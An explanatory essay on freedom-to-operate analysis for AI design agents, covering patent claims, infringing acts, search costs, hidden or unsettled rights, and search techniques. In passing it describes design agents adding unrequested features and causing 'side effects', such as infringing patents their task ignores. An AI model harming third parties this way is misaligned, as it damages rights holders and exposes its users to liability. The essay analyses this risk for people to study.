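# Can AI design agents respect patents and other rights they cannot list?

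## Design agents, third-party rights and freedom to operate

Freedom to operate (FTO) is the ability to make, use or sell a product in a given country without infringing rights in force there. Those rights are mostly patents, but they also include copyrights, design rights and trade secrets, and they usually belong to third parties. Before launching a product, a company normally commissions an FTO analysis, which searches for rights the product might infringe and compares them with the product.

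The same problem now arises for design agents, meaning AI systems that design molecules, code, circuits or other products with little human review of each one. An agent can produce designs faster than a patent lawyer can read them. Its instructions describe what the user wants but usually leave out third-party rights, the rights of anyone other than the agent's user or maker.

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, March 2026) describes an agent that worked on its own for 12 hours from a brief, a 219-word list of requirements for a small processor. It delivered several versions of a complete layout in the file format that chip factories take as input. The brief specified the instruction set, a five-stage pipeline and a target clock rate, but did not mention patents. The agent decided by itself to forward results early between pipeline stages and to build a particular fast multiplier,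 neither of which the brief requested. If another chip company owned a patent on that way of forwarding results, the user could have a legal problem because of a feature they never requested and may not know is there. Whether they did would depend on the exact wording of the patent and on what happened next to the layout file.

### Claims and elements

A patent owner can exclude others only from what the patent's claims define, as the World Intellectual Property Organization explains in *Tool 5 Freedom to Operate*, a guide for product developers. The description and drawings, which make up most of the document, help a reader understand the invention. Each claim is a numbered sentence. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) divides a claim into three parts: a preamble that names the technical field, a linking phrase such as "comprising" or "consisting of", and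 a body that lists the requirements, which are called elements.

WIPO's guide follows an illustrative company that wants to turn rubbish into fuel, and it includes a sentence written as a patent claim. Shortened, the claim describes a vessel-based method of producing biofuel from organic solid waste by hydrolysing the waste to make its carbon available and having microbes in a bioreactor turn that carbon into fuel. If this were a granted claim, a rival plant that did all of these things would infringe it. A plant that hydrolysed the same waste in the same vessels, but then made the fuel with heat and a catalyst, would not literally infringe it, because it would not use microbes.

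Under the all-elements rule, a product infringes a claim only if it meets every element. A designer can therefore avoid a claim by leaving an element out, but generally not by adding something. The word "comprising" leaves the list of elements open, so a plant with the two steps plus a clever sensor system still infringes. "Consisting of" closes the list, which makes the claim much narrower. A short claim tends to be more dangerous than a long one because it has fewer elements that a designer could leave out.

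Most patents contain several claims, some of which build on others. In WIPO's example, claim 4 covers the method of claim 1 but also requires that the microbes include an extremophilic fungus, one that thrives in harsh conditions. A plant that uses ordinary yeast does not infringe claim 4 but still infringes claim 1. If a plant does not literally infringe claim 1, it cannot literally infringe claim 4, which contains every element of claim 1. Checking claim 1 first can therefore save a good deal of work.

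The rule has a simple logical form. A design d infringes a claim c if, for every element e of c, d meets e. Infringing a single claim is enough to infringe the patent. So d is free of patents in a country only if

for every claim c in force there, there is at least one element e of c that d does not meet.

Showing that a design avoids one claim is therefore fairly easy, because the design only has to lack one of the claim's elements. Showing this for every claim in force is harder, because some of those claims have not turned up in any search. The formula also treats "meets" as a yes or no question, but courts have to interpret the words of a claim and can sometimes accept an equivalent in place of an element.

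### Copying and independent creation

Copyright protects against copying, so a programmer who writes the same routine as someone else without copying it has not infringed, and can defend a lawsuit by showing independent creation. Patent law has no such general defence. Section 271 of the US patent statute (govinfo, *Infringement of patent*) covers anyone who "without authority makes, uses, offers to sell, or sells any patented invention" in the United States during the patent's term, or who imports it. The provision does not require knowledge or intent, so someone who independently invents the same thing without having heard of the patent still infringes it. *Freedom to operate*, on the Swiss government's portal for small companies (kmu.admin.ch), warns that even an unintentional infringer may have to withdraw the product or pay damages.

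Section 273 of US patent law gives some protection to a person who was already using an invention commercially and in good faith in the United States, generally at least a year before the patent application. This helps a factory that has long used a secret process, but is of little use for a process that an agent has only just devised.

Design rights protect the appearance of a product. A registered EU design or a US design patent binds even people who have never seen it, while the EU's unregistered design right prohibits only copying. Trade secret law is similar to copyright in that it forbids taking or using a secret improperly but leaves anyone free to discover the same thing independently.

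Which precautions can work for a design agent depends on this difference. In a clean room, the designers never see the protected work and so cannot copy it. An agent could work under similar conditions if its developers kept that work out of its training data and the files it reads. This is a demanding condition. If a model was trained on a large share of the world's published code, its developers can hardly assume that a routine it writes is an independent creation. Meeting the condition would address copyright and trade secrets but not patents, for which a person or a program has to examine the claims themselves.

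### Which acts infringe

The US list of infringing acts includes making, using, offering to sell, selling and importing, but not designing. A claim to a compound covers the substance, not a structural formula in a file, and a claim to a chip likewise does not cover a layout file. Nobody could have infringed a chip claim by manufacturing the processor layout of Krishna and colleagues as it stood, because it uses a research model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs.

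Patent infringement usually begins when someone acts on a design, so a good deal depends on how much of that the agent does itself. However, some patents claim a method of designing something, which an agent could carry out by doing its job. Others claim a storage medium that holds a certain program, and saving the program may amount to making the claimed medium.

In chemistry, AI agents can now carry out most of the work of making a chosen compound. *Vibe synthesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Zhejiang University in which a chemist names a target and a group of agents chooses the route, operates the laboratory devices and checks the product. In one demonstration the system made 0.95 grams of an intermediate for a class of drug candidates that block a sodium channel, and in another it carried out a ten-step synthesis of catharanthine, a precursor of anticancer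 drugs. Across the longer campaigns, active human input made up no more than 7.5% of the recorded actions and outcomes, and simple confirmations no more than 5.2%.

For patent purposes, such a system makes things. The US statute sets no minimum quantity, so producing a gram of a claimed compound counts as making it, although a laboratory in Hangzhou is subject to Chinese patents, not American ones. The catharanthine route dates from 1987, so any patent filed on it then would have expired long ago. However, a newer reagent or procedure that an agent substitutes into one of the ten steps might be patented separately.

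That last possibility matters because patents can claim processes as well as substances. In June 2026, OpenAI reported in *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* that its model GPT-5.4, working with a system from the company Molecule.one, had found an additive that raised the yield of a coupling reaction for over 80% of the starting materials tested. According to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, the AI picked the research area, generated and rated the proposals, and ran the experiments. If someone else had already held a patent on running the reaction with that additive, every run in a country where the patent was in force would have used the patented process. Moving the work abroad would not fully solve the problem, because under section 271 a person also infringes by importing into the United States, or selling there,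 a product made by a process patented there, unless later steps have materially changed the product or it has become a trivial part of another product.

Designing and using are closest together in software, because running a program carries out the method it implements. A coding agent typically writes a function and tests it within a minute, so its operator may have used a patented method before anyone has decided to release anything. Agents that can send email or place orders add further risks, because an offer to sell a patented product counts as infringement even before the product exists, and an order to a foreign supplier can lead to an infringing import.

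The US statute, as published on govinfo, allows drug developers to make and use a patented invention solely for purposes reasonably related to submitting information to drug regulators. This exemption covers much of the work towards clinical trials but not commercial sale, and it is less certain how far back into early discovery it extends. Many other countries also exempt experiments on the patented invention itself.

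People who only hand over a design can also be liable if they actively induce someone else to infringe. Gregory Kline, a lawyer at Thermo Fisher Scientific, gives an example in Bloomberg Government's *Invisible AI Patent Risks Your Legal Team Is Probably Missing* (2026). An employee asks a language model for a laboratory method and puts the answer into a product's user manual. The research team considers the method routine, so nobody tells the patent lawyers. Six months after the product ships, a patent owner writes to the company. The company is liable for its own use of the method before the letter, whether or not it knew of the patent. After the letter, every customer who follows the manual is a direct infringer, and the company induces their infringement if it keeps distributing the manual.

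Kline's explanation of how this gets past a careful company seems right, and it applies more strongly to agents. A journal article lists authors and citations, and a patent search returns owners and numbered claims, so a researcher who reads either has some reason to ask about rights. A model's answer includes none of this information. In the manual example, an employee might at least have asked, but there is no such person when a design agent sends its output straight to a laboratory or a test server.

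### How companies check

An agent cannot establish freedom to operate (FTO) by checking that its designs are new. To assess novelty, an examiner compares an invention with everything public before the filing date, anywhere in the world. Any passage can count, including those in journal articles, expired patents and abandoned applications. An FTO analysis instead considers only patent claims that are in force, or may soon be, in the countries where the company will act.

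A design can be new without being free to use, or the reverse. An exact copy of a machine from a patent that expired ten years ago is not new, but that patent no longer prevents anyone from making it. A new and even patentable invention may still fall under somebody else's broader claim. WIPO's article *IP and Business* (2005) explains that a patent lets its owner stop others from selling the invention but does not confer a right to sell it. Its example is the Cohen-Boyer patent on recombinant DNA. For many years, anyone selling a new technology that relied on that technique had to pay for a licence, however original their own contribution. *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents agents that propose novel macrocycles (large ring-shaped molecules), but calling the molecules "novel" does not indicate whether there is freedom to operate.

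The analysis usually has five steps: describe the product, search for relevant rights, compare them with the product, decide what to do, and keep watching afterwards. WIPO's fuel example shows how the first three fit together. The company writes down what the product is, where it will be sold and when, and drafts a description in the style of a patent claim. It then breaks the product into subsystems, including parts bought from suppliers, because the organisms, tanks and sensors may each fall under a different patent. The company searches using keywords and the patent offices' classification codes. One way to check the search is to see whether it finds the relevant patents the company already knew about.

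In the example, the company ends up with five documents and scores each from 1 to 10 for closeness to its own product. The three closest, with average scores of 6.5, 6 and 5.5, pose no infringement risk in themselves because the applicants abandoned two and the Korean office refused the third. The two granted patents score only 4 and 1.5. An examiner assessing novelty would care most about the first three, but a freedom-to-operate analysis can set them aside and focus on the claims of the two granted patents. Similarity scores can't show whether the product infringes those claims, because a product can closely resemble a patent but lack one claimed element, or look quite different and meet every element. In a full analysis, a lawyer draws up a claim chart, a table that compares each element of a claim with the matching feature of the product, if there is one.

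If a patent blocks the product, the company can buy or license the patent, change the product, or try to have the patent revoked. It then has to keep monitoring patents, because an application that was pending at the time of the search may be granted later. *A Systems-Based Approach to Freedom to Operate*, a guide for product teams by the US law firm Barnes & Thornburg, points out that competitors can also file follow-on applications with broader claims after a launch.

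WIPO writes that a freedom-to-operate (FTO) analysis can never give an absolute guarantee, and the *Brochure Freedom to Operate* (2024) from RVO, the Dutch enterprise agency, describes it as a risk analysis. The effort varies widely. According to kmu.admin.ch, one or two days of searching can be enough for a simple product with one new feature and a few markets, while a microprocessor or a smartphone may contain thousands of potentially patented innovations.

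The procedure also assumes a human pace. Barnes & Thornburg recommend a full legal opinion once the design is effectively frozen, and accept that a company with many products cannot afford one for each. Sanandan Malhotra, a patent lawyer at Novo Nordisk, complains in Bloomberg Government's *Pharma Patent Searches Need Upgrade to Match Modern Innovations* (2026) that drug companies still tend to search around a few lead candidates at fixed milestones and then set the results aside. It is hard to say where the milestone would be for an agent. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that went from a plain-language specification to a finished chip layout, including the final physical checks, with no human intervention after the start. Any patent check in a process like that would have to be an automatic screen, which searches for relevant rights and marks each design as clear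 or flagged.

### Infringement as a side effect

AI safety researchers use the term "side effect" for harm that an agent does to something its instructions did not mention. In the standard example, a robot told to carry a box across a room knocks over a vase because the vase is in its shortest path and its task gives the vase no weight. Similarly, an agent told to maximise a processor's speed could infringe someone else's patent because its task does not take the patent into account.

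Infringing a patent is in some ways harder to avoid than breaking the vase. A camera can detect a vase, but nothing in a chip simulator or a reaction flask changes when a design meets the last element of a claim. Harder optimisation should also make collisions more frequent, since people tend to patent solutions they think are good, and the agent is looking for good solutions. An expert cited in *AI's chipmaking frontier may face patent infringement hurdles* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) warns that AI can spread an infringing design across thousands of chips unnoticed. However, an infringement is not always a serious harm, because the patent owner may be happy to grant a licence and some patents would not survive a challenge in court.

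The owner of the robot can protect the vase by mentioning it. To protect patents the same way, the user of a design agent would have to name, before the design exists, every claim it might meet among the millions of patents in force.

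## Why the rights that bear on a design cannot all be listed

A right that bears on a design may be in a public database, but nobody has had time to read it. It may be worded in a way that a search misses. It may not be public yet. Or it may be easy to find, but nobody will know what it covers until a court decides. Machine reading helps a great deal with unread rights and somewhat with rights that searches miss, but it does little about rights that are still secret or open to interpretation.

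### Two million attorneys

Mulligan and Lee (2013) argue in *Scaling the Patent System* that companies in some industries ignore patents when they develop products because finding the relevant patents costs too much when the patents have no natural index. A land registry has such an index because every plot has a location, so a clerk can go straight to the right record however many there are. If the clerk filed the records at random, someone looking for one plot might have to read them all.

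In chemistry, patents can be looked up by formula rather than by location. A chemist can enter a molecule into a database such as STN and get back the patents and other literature on it, and doubling the number of chemical patents hardly lengthens the search. This works somewhat less well for claims that cover thousands of compounds through one generic formula, but software has no comparable way to look up patents. Applicants can describe a program in any terms they like, including invented ones, and very little code may be enough to infringe. One of Mulligan and Lee's examples is a patent on opening a new browser window when a visitor tries to leave a web page, which takes three lines of code. They conclude that the only reliable way to find every patent a program infringes is for a person to look at all the software patents.

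Mulligan and Lee then estimate how much work it would take for every American firm that writes software to check every new software patent. They count about 600,000 such firms, since most companies of any size have an IT department that automates things, and the patent office was issuing around 40,000 software patents a year. That makes 24 billion pairs of a firm and a patent, which would take 4 billion hours to check at ten minutes a pair. If an attorney works 2,000 hours a year and charges $100 an hour, the work would require two million attorneys and cost $400 billion a year. The United States had about 40,000 registered patent attorneys and agents. Mulligan and Lee call the dollar figure highly speculative, but even if it is far too high, there would still be too few attorneys to do the work.

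The same multiplication shows that reading every patent is feasible in some fields, such as corkscrews. The office granted 301 patents in the corkscrew classes between 1992 and 2011. With at most 1,500 manufacturers, and ten minutes to check each manufacturer against each patent, about forty attorneys could clear every corkscrew on the market in a year. One person could read all the patents in about eight weeks.

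### What survives of the estimate

Sichelman (2015), in *Are There Too Many Patents to Search?*, dismissed the $400 billion as "simply ridiculous". Sichelman had run a software company and read thousands of patents as an attorney. In his experience, about 90% of the patents in a clearance search take six minutes, 9% an hour and 1% two hours, an average of 12 minutes. He also thought far fewer firms had to search and each had far fewer patents to review. The attorney count in his column below follows from his inputs, at 2,000 hours per attorney a year.

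| | Mulligan and Lee | Sichelman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms that need to check | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| New software patents a year | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Patents each firm reviews | 40,000 | 3,500 |
| Minutes per patent | 10 | 12 |
| Hours a year, all firms | 4 billion | 42 million |
| Full-time attorneys | 2 million | 21,000 |
| Hourly rate | $100 | $200 |
| Cost a year | $400 billion | $8.4 billion |

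Mulligan and Lee's software estimate allows ten minutes per patent, which is less than Sichelman's own average. The hour per patent that he first objects to appears only in their simplified model of an imaginary widget industry. The disagreement is therefore about the number of firms, which he cuts by a factor of ten, and the number of patents per firm, which he cuts by a factor of about eleven.

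He leaves out firms that are very unlikely to face a lawsuit or a demand for a licence. Owners of software patents were suing only about 1,000 defendants a year. The low risk is a good reason for a small company not to spend money on searching, but it doesn't affect whether the company infringes. Someone who wants an agent to respect other people's rights, and not just to avoid being sued, can't leave firms out on this basis.

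Sichelman cuts the number of patents by assuming that 10% of new software patents are potentially relevant to a given company, and then removing 30% of those because they have lapsed, or because the company already has a licence or could easily get one. The 30% seems reasonable. The 10% is based on his experience that an intelligent search usually removes 90% to 95% of the patents or more, but he doesn't measure how many relevant patents such a search wrongly removes.

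US patent 4,528,643, filed in 1983, describes a machine for shops that would produce music tapes and other recordings on demand. Its owner later asserted it against companies that sold software and documents over the internet. Mulligan and Lee point out that a lawyer clearing an online shop would probably not have found the patent with a keyword search, because it mentions neither the internet nor personal computers.

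Finding only half of the relevant patents still reduces the risk of a lawsuit, so Mulligan and Lee go too far in the other direction when they write that it has little value because the owners of the other half can still sue. Suppose a product infringes ten patents and each carries an independent 5% chance of a lawsuit. The chance of at least one lawsuit is then about 40%. If the company finds five of the patents and designs around them, the chance falls to about 23%, which is a real gain but still far from freedom to operate.

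On balance, Sichelman is the better guide to what a sensible company would spend, but Mulligan and Lee are right that no search short of reading everything can guarantee a complete list. Even by Sichelman's lower estimate, the work would occupy about half of the country's patent attorneys and agents. He also cites a 2008 survey in which about 25% of software start-ups regularly reviewed patents, compared with 65% to 75% in other fields, which fits the view that software is unusually hard to clear.

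The patent law firm SLW defends software searches more strongly. Its *Are Software Patent FTO's Really that Hard to Do?* puts the cost of researching a start-up's core ideas at under $25,000, partly because each supplier is responsible for its own layer of the software. A company that buys a database program, for example, does not have to check the program for patent infringement. This works less well for a coding agent that writes a component itself, since no supplier is responsible for that component.

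SLW also disputes the view that software patents cannot be indexed. It suggests that the patent office or someone else could index what the claims cover for as little as $200 a patent. The firm had helped develop a product that does this, so it has an interest in the answer.

### The cost of having a machine read everything

Mulligan and Lee thought that software patents could in theory have a search engine as good as the chemical databases, but doubted that one would exist any time soon. Sichelman was more hopeful, having seen Google present software that reviewed patents in minutes, more accurately than Google's own lawyers did in four hours. He guessed that such tools would cut the cost of clearance by 75% or more within a decade or two. Language models have cut the cost of the first reading of a patent by much more than that.

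For a design agent, the number to multiply by is the number of designs, not firms. Suppose that a language model compares one design with the claims of every patent in force. Assume that:

- the claims of an average patent come to 1,500 tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge;
- the model reads each set of claims once and does not read the rest of the patent;
- the description of the design and the model's answers are short enough to ignore;
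- reading costs $1 per million tokens.

For about three million US patents, the model reads 4.5 billion tokens, which costs $4,500 for one design and $45 million for 10,000 candidate designs. The number of US patents in force had grown to 3.5 million by 2024, with 19.7 million in force worldwide, according to WIPO's *IP Facts and Figures 2025* (2025).

| Patents read | Tokens per design | One design | 10,000 designs |
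| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 million (US, round figure) | 4.5 billion | $4,500 | $45 million |
| 3.5 million (US, 2024) | 5.25 billion | $5,250 | $52.5 million |
| 19.7 million (worldwide, 2024) | 29.6 billion | $29,550 | $295.5 million |

The $1 price is an assumption, and the totals scale with it. If the model cost ten times as much, the US figure would be $52,500 per design. For comparison, attorneys charging $100 an hour would cost about $58 million per design if they spent ten minutes on each of the 3.5 million patents.

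So unread rights are no longer much of an obstacle for a single product. They are still an obstacle for an agent that generates thousands of candidates, unless it does the full reading only for the few it is about to build. Keeping up with new patents is cheap by comparison. The US office granted 323,272 patents in 2025, according to Digital Science's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026), and reading them all would cost about $485 per design.

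The weakest assumption is probably that the design can be described briefly. A molecule fits on one line, but a program of 100,000 lines might come to a million tokens. Having the model reread the whole program alongside each US patent would cost about $3.5 million, before any discount for repeated text. Summarising the program first would be much cheaper, but a summary could easily leave out three lines that open a browser window.

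Errors also add up over so many comparisons. If the model wrongly flagged one patent in a thousand, it would raise about 3,500 false alarms for each design. If a lawyer charging $200 an hour spent an hour on each alarm, checking them would cost $700,000, over a hundred times as much as the reading.

Reading patents was never the largest cost of clearing a design. In Patent Progress' *‘Freedom To Operate’ Isn’t Even Close To Free* (2018), Josh Landau, a lawyer for a technology industry association, estimates the cost of clearing a simple medical device. A $25,000 search yields 2,000 patents, and a lawyer spends five minutes on each, for $33,000. Between 50 and 100 of them need about an hour more. About 20 then need a formal opinion at $15,000 each, which accounts for $300,000 of a total of nearly $400,000. Having a machine do the search and the first reading for $5,250 would save about $53,000.

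It would be cheaper to have a model break every claim into its elements once and keep the results as an index, much as SLW proposed. At the assumed price, this might cost tens of thousands of dollars for the whole country, allowing for the higher price of text that a model writes. Each new design would then need only a lookup. But a lookup can miss a claim that describes the same design in other words, so some rights would still go unfound even though the model had read them.

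### Rights that are not yet visible

Patent offices generally keep an application secret for 18 months from its earliest filing date. According to WIPO's *Patents highlights*, the US office receives about 600,000 applications a year, so up to 900,000 may be unpublished at any moment. The true number is lower because many applications build on earlier ones, so some or all of their 18 months have already passed when they are filed. A pending application does not bind anyone, but the office may grant it after a company has committed to a design.

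Some rights become public only once they are in force. An American applicant who does not file abroad can ask the patent office to keep the application secret until grant, and a fast examination can finish before the usual publication at 18 months. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) found that the office had granted some of OpenAI's patents only nine or ten months after filing.

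New claims can also appear after an application is published. In the United States, an applicant with a pending application can file a continuation, a follow-on application that keeps the original filing date but has new claims. As long as the original description supports those claims, the applicant can study a competitor's product after its launch and write them to cover it. Screening the product against every published claim on launch day would not have caught these claims, because they had not been written yet.

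One application can lead to new patents for many years. In April 2026 a text analytics company accused Microsoft's Copilot assistant of infringing three patents on searching multiple documents. All three stem from a February 2007 application, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s Copilot Targeted in Inventor’s AI Search Patent Suit* (2026). The patent office had granted all of them before Copilot existed, so a thorough enough reader could have found them.

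Some of the patents asserted against a product may not have been granted when it launched. Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI in Texas on August 31, 2026. *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the suit involves five patents, with claimed priority going back to March 2011. Two of them, on a conversational system and a vector-based search method, were granted only in May 2025, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Naomi Felina Moneypenny*. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so even a perfect search of granted patents at the launch would have missed both. The dates alone don't show that anyone wrote the claims with ChatGPT in mind. Showing that would require comparing the successive drafts in the patent office's files.

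Between February and August 2025, the same inventors received twelve patents titled "Iterative attention-based neural network training and processing". In November 2026, a Texas company sued Anthropic over patents on AI attention, as Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reported. In *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic*, Hetzscholdt (2026) published an analysis that ChatGPT wrote from the complaints. It attributes the five patents at issue to these inventors and counts 1,080 claims in them. If the count is right, the five patents average 216 claims each, and 1,500 tokens would cover only a small part of one patent.

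Claims can change even after a patent has been granted and challenged. A footnote in Mulligan and Lee describes a patent from 1991 on a "Remote Query Communications System". Its owner tried to enforce it in 2000, which led to all sixteen claims being invalidated but a seventeenth being added. In 2007 the owner asserted the new claim against the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, and several companies for having JPEG images on their websites. An initial re-examination then found the new claim invalid on nineteen grounds.

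Copyrights are even harder to list, because a copyright arises as soon as someone writes a work down and the owner never has to register it, so waiting does not make the list complete. The US Copyright Office's register contains only what people chose to submit. Much of the world's code is not in it, and some has never been public. A developer who cannot rule out that an agent has copied something therefore has no complete register to check the agent's code against.

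### Rights whose meaning is not settled

Even a complete and current list of rights would contain wording that people interpret differently. Whether the 1983 patent on the shop machine covered internet sales depended on two phrases in its claims. In 2001 the US appeals court for patent cases held that a "point of sale location" could be a customer's home. It also held that the "material objects" onto which the machine copied information did not include the customer's own computer, because the objects had to be for sale and meant for use on some other device. The lawsuit was by then six years old, and it ended in dismissals and settlements a year and a half later. Mulligan and Lee still consider the patent's exact scope unclear.

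A language model could have read that claim in a second and estimated the probability that it covered an online shop, but it could not have looked up the answer, because there was none until the court ruled. Anthropic may now be in a similar position. In July 2026 the University of Tennessee's research foundation sued it over two patents on machine learning inspired by neuroscience. Reuters' *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network technology* (2026) describes the suit as probably the first patent case against the company. If the parties don't settle, whether the patents' claims cover a commercial language model will depend on how the court reads their terms.

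Courts can also rule that a granted patent was never valid. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a federal court in California dismissed a lawsuit against OpenAI over text-to-video patents because it found that they claimed an abstract idea without an inventive concept. Until then, a careful screen would reasonably have included these patents, and an agent that followed it might have given up a design unnecessarily.

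## Describing the design and searching for patents

No search can list every right that bears on a design, but a screen still has to find as many as it can. It therefore needs a description of the design in the kind of terms patent claims use, and a record of what the agent will do with the design, where and when.

### From a design to a list of features

WIPO's *Identifying Inventions in the Public Domain* (2020), a training guide for FTO searchers, begins with an interview of the inventor. The searcher asks which components and steps the invention needs to work, which are optional, what each one does, which quantities are critical and what substitutes the inventor has tried. In one example, an inventor makes a glue for metal by mixing compounds X and Y, heating the mixture to 70°C for ten minutes, letting it cool and adding a pinch of compound Z. The glue fails if Z is added while the mixture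 is still hot, so the cooling is essential. The inventor never tried other heating temperatures, so nobody knows whether 70°C matters. The broadest description therefore omits that figure and covers any method of combining X and Y, heating them, cooling them to room temperature and mixing in Z.

The searcher then looks for patents on each part of the description: X, Y, Z, the mixture XY, the finished glue and each of the steps. The all-elements rule makes this necessary, because someone may hold a patent on compound Y alone, and everyone who makes the glue uses Y. The searcher therefore looks for claims whose elements are all in the design, rather than for patents that resemble it. A database query for "X AND Y AND Z" would miss the patent on Y, because it returns only patents that mention all three compounds. "X OR Y OR Z" would find that patent, along with many irrelevant ones.

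A design agent's list of features has to come from the design, not from the user's brief. The processor agent described earlier chose its own multiplier and way of forwarding results, and a list based on the brief would include neither. A language model can draft the list from the design files and the agent's log, then write it in the style of a patent claim, as WIPO recommends. The list should include any optional features in the design. A patent on an optional feature is as binding as a patent on an essential one, though the agent can respond by leaving the feature out.

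It is hard to say how finely to divide a design, because a coarse list misses patents on small parts and a finer one requires many more searches. WIPO treats distillation as two steps, heating a mixture and collecting what separates, but suggests that a searcher can stop at a part the client buys as a finished product. Soltmann's European Patent Office slides, *Freedom-to-Operate (FTO) Assessment*, note that the order of the steps in a process often matters but that hardly any search can capture it, so someone has to check the order by reading the patents.

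### Countries, dates and planned acts

Another example in the guide shows how much the answer depends on place and time. An innovator wants to make and sell Component Z, which comes from mixing ingredients X and Y under heat and pressure. In country A in 2020, four patents stand in the way:

- one on X, which expires in 2024;
- one on Y, which expires in 2026;
- one on the mixing method, which expires in 2028;
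- one on Component Z itself, which expires in 2030.

In country C, nobody patented the ingredients or the method, and the owner of the patent on Component Z stopped paying renewal fees in 2015. Apparently, anyone can make the same product there in 2020 without a licence.

A screen therefore needs a list of planned acts, each with a country and a period. For a drug candidate, the list might include making a gram in a German laboratory next month and selling tablets in the United States from 2032. A US patent that expires in 2030 does not affect those sales, but a German patent that expires in the same year could affect the laboratory work. Soltmann advises checking whether all the production happens in one country. Users of a coding agent may not know which country its servers are in. In that case the screen should either search every country where the agent might run or clear the design only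 for the countries it has searched.

A poorly chosen database can cause the search to miss relevant patents. According to WIPO, the large free databases lack some national collections, especially those of smaller developing countries, and some databases do not let users search the claims separately from the rest of the text. The search needs to cover at least 20 years of published applications and granted patents.

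### Which designs to search, and when

Companies often search before they have fully defined a product, according to kmu.admin.ch. Soltmann recommends a preliminary check before costly development starts, and further checks once the list of features is fixed and before the product reaches the market. An agent's work has similar stages but starts with far more designs.

Suppose an agent generates 10,000 candidates, shortlists 50 and builds one. The screen runs 20 searches per design, one for each feature, and a language model reads the claims of the first 100 patents from each search. This takes 3 million tokens per design, which costs $3 at the prices assumed in the previous section. Suppose also that the model flags one design in ten and that a lawyer charging $200 an hour spends an hour on each flagged design.

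| Stage | Designs | Machine reading | Lawyer's time | Work lost if a patent blocks the design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every candidate | 10,000 | $30,000 | $200,000 | Almost none |
| Shortlist | 50 | $150 | $1,000 | Simulations and early tests |
| Final design | 1 | $3 | $20 on average | Most of the development |

The lawyer is the main expense at every stage, so it would be sensible to bring one in only for the shortlist. A search could still cover every candidate, with the agent handling any flags itself by changing or dropping the design. Some good designs would be lost to false alarms, but this matters little when the agent has thousands of others. For the final design, the full reading of every patent in force is worth paying for.

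The search also has to come before the first act that could infringe. For a molecule this means before synthesis, which usually leaves time to search only the shortlist. For a program it means before the first test run, so it is too late to search once the final version is ready.

Many candidates differ in only one or two features. Soltmann suggests asking whether a search can focus on what has changed since an earlier product. An agent's screen could search the shared features once and then only the new feature of each variant. This is safe only if the first search is recent and the second includes claims that combine the new feature with old ones.

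### Keywords, classification codes and citations

Keyword search is the easiest method to understand. A Boolean query returns every document that contains a specified combination of words. A ranking formula such as BM25 scores each document by how often it contains the query's words, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for the document's length.

Both methods miss patents that describe the same thing in other words. *Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models* (Chikkamath, Andersson and Endres, 2026) gives the example of a "wireless power transfer system", which other patents may call "inductive charging", "contactless energy transmission" or "resonant coupling". A patent may also introduce "a heat-resistant composite material" once and then use only "the material". Words with several meanings bring up unrelated patents, as when a search for "crown" returns dental work,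 gear parts and bottle caps.

A search needs broader terms as well as synonyms, because claims are often worded more generally than the design. WIPO gives the example of a drug that contains aspirin and the antihistamine acrivastine. A claim might cover it as "a pain reliever and an antihistamine" without naming either compound, so the searcher also has to search for each ingredient's class and function. For molecules, searching by chemical structure avoids much of this difficulty.

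Patent offices also label each document with classification codes for its technical field. The codes do not depend on the patent's wording or language, and they distinguish patents about computer mice from those about the animal. But offices assign the codes to organise their files, not to identify infringement. Chikkamath and colleagues point out that two patents in the same narrow group may have no legal bearing on each other, while a highly relevant one may belong to a different group.

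WIPO recommends combining words and codes, and demonstrates this on a wood polish made of acrylic resin and zinc oxide nanoparticles that protects garden furniture from the sun. The search for zinc oxide returned 71,978 documents, the one for acrylates 7,160 and the one for wood polish 108. Much of the difference comes from how WIPO built the queries. The zinc oxide query accepted any document that mentioned the substance in its claims or had one of two codes. The wood polish query required a mention of wood in the abstract as well as one of several codes. It would miss a patent on a coating for all outdoor surfaces if the abstract did not mention wood, even though the polish might infringe that patent. WIPO found no relevant codes for sun protection.

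A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 71,978 zinc oxide documents would need six years of full-time work. A language model could read their claims for about $108 at the assumed price. A screen can therefore use much broader queries than a human searcher, and should generally join search terms with OR rather than AND.

Citations let a searcher find patents without relying on words or codes. Patents cite earlier patents, so a searcher who has found one relevant document can follow its citations back to older ones and forward to newer ones that cite it. For FTO the forward direction is usually more useful, because older patents are more likely to have expired. A new design has no citations, so this method can only extend another search. It also misses recent patents that nobody has cited yet, and there may be few citations to follow. In a collection of 113,148 patents on assistive technology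 (equipment for people with disabilities), about 60% had no usable citation to another patent in the collection.

### Embeddings

That collection comes from Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings*, who used it to compare 22 search models, counting BM25 as one of them. Most were embedding models, which turn a text into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Training gives texts on similar subjects vectors that point in similar directions. To compare a query vector q with a document vector d, the program computes the cosine of the angle between them,

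cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

and returns the documents with the highest values. Two patents on wireless charging can therefore end up close together even if they have few words in common.

The test used 46,069 patents as queries and counted a result as correct if the query patent cited it. The best model, which has 8 billion parameters, found 51.3% of the cited patents in its first 100 results, compared with 35.5% for BM25. In the first ten results, it found 23.7% and BM25 found 17.4%. Larger models did not always do better, and the largest, with 12 billion parameters, ranked below one with 0.6 billion.

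All the models did much worse when the cited patent belonged to a different category, as when a mobility patent cites one on vision. Each model's first ten results received a score from 0 to 1, with more credit for correct results near the top. The best model's average score fell from 0.188 within a category to 0.082 across categories, and the other models' scores fell by a similar proportion. This is a serious weakness for FTO, since designers are least likely to know about patents from an unexpected field. One example is the 1983 patent on a music machine for shops, which its owner later asserted against internet companies.

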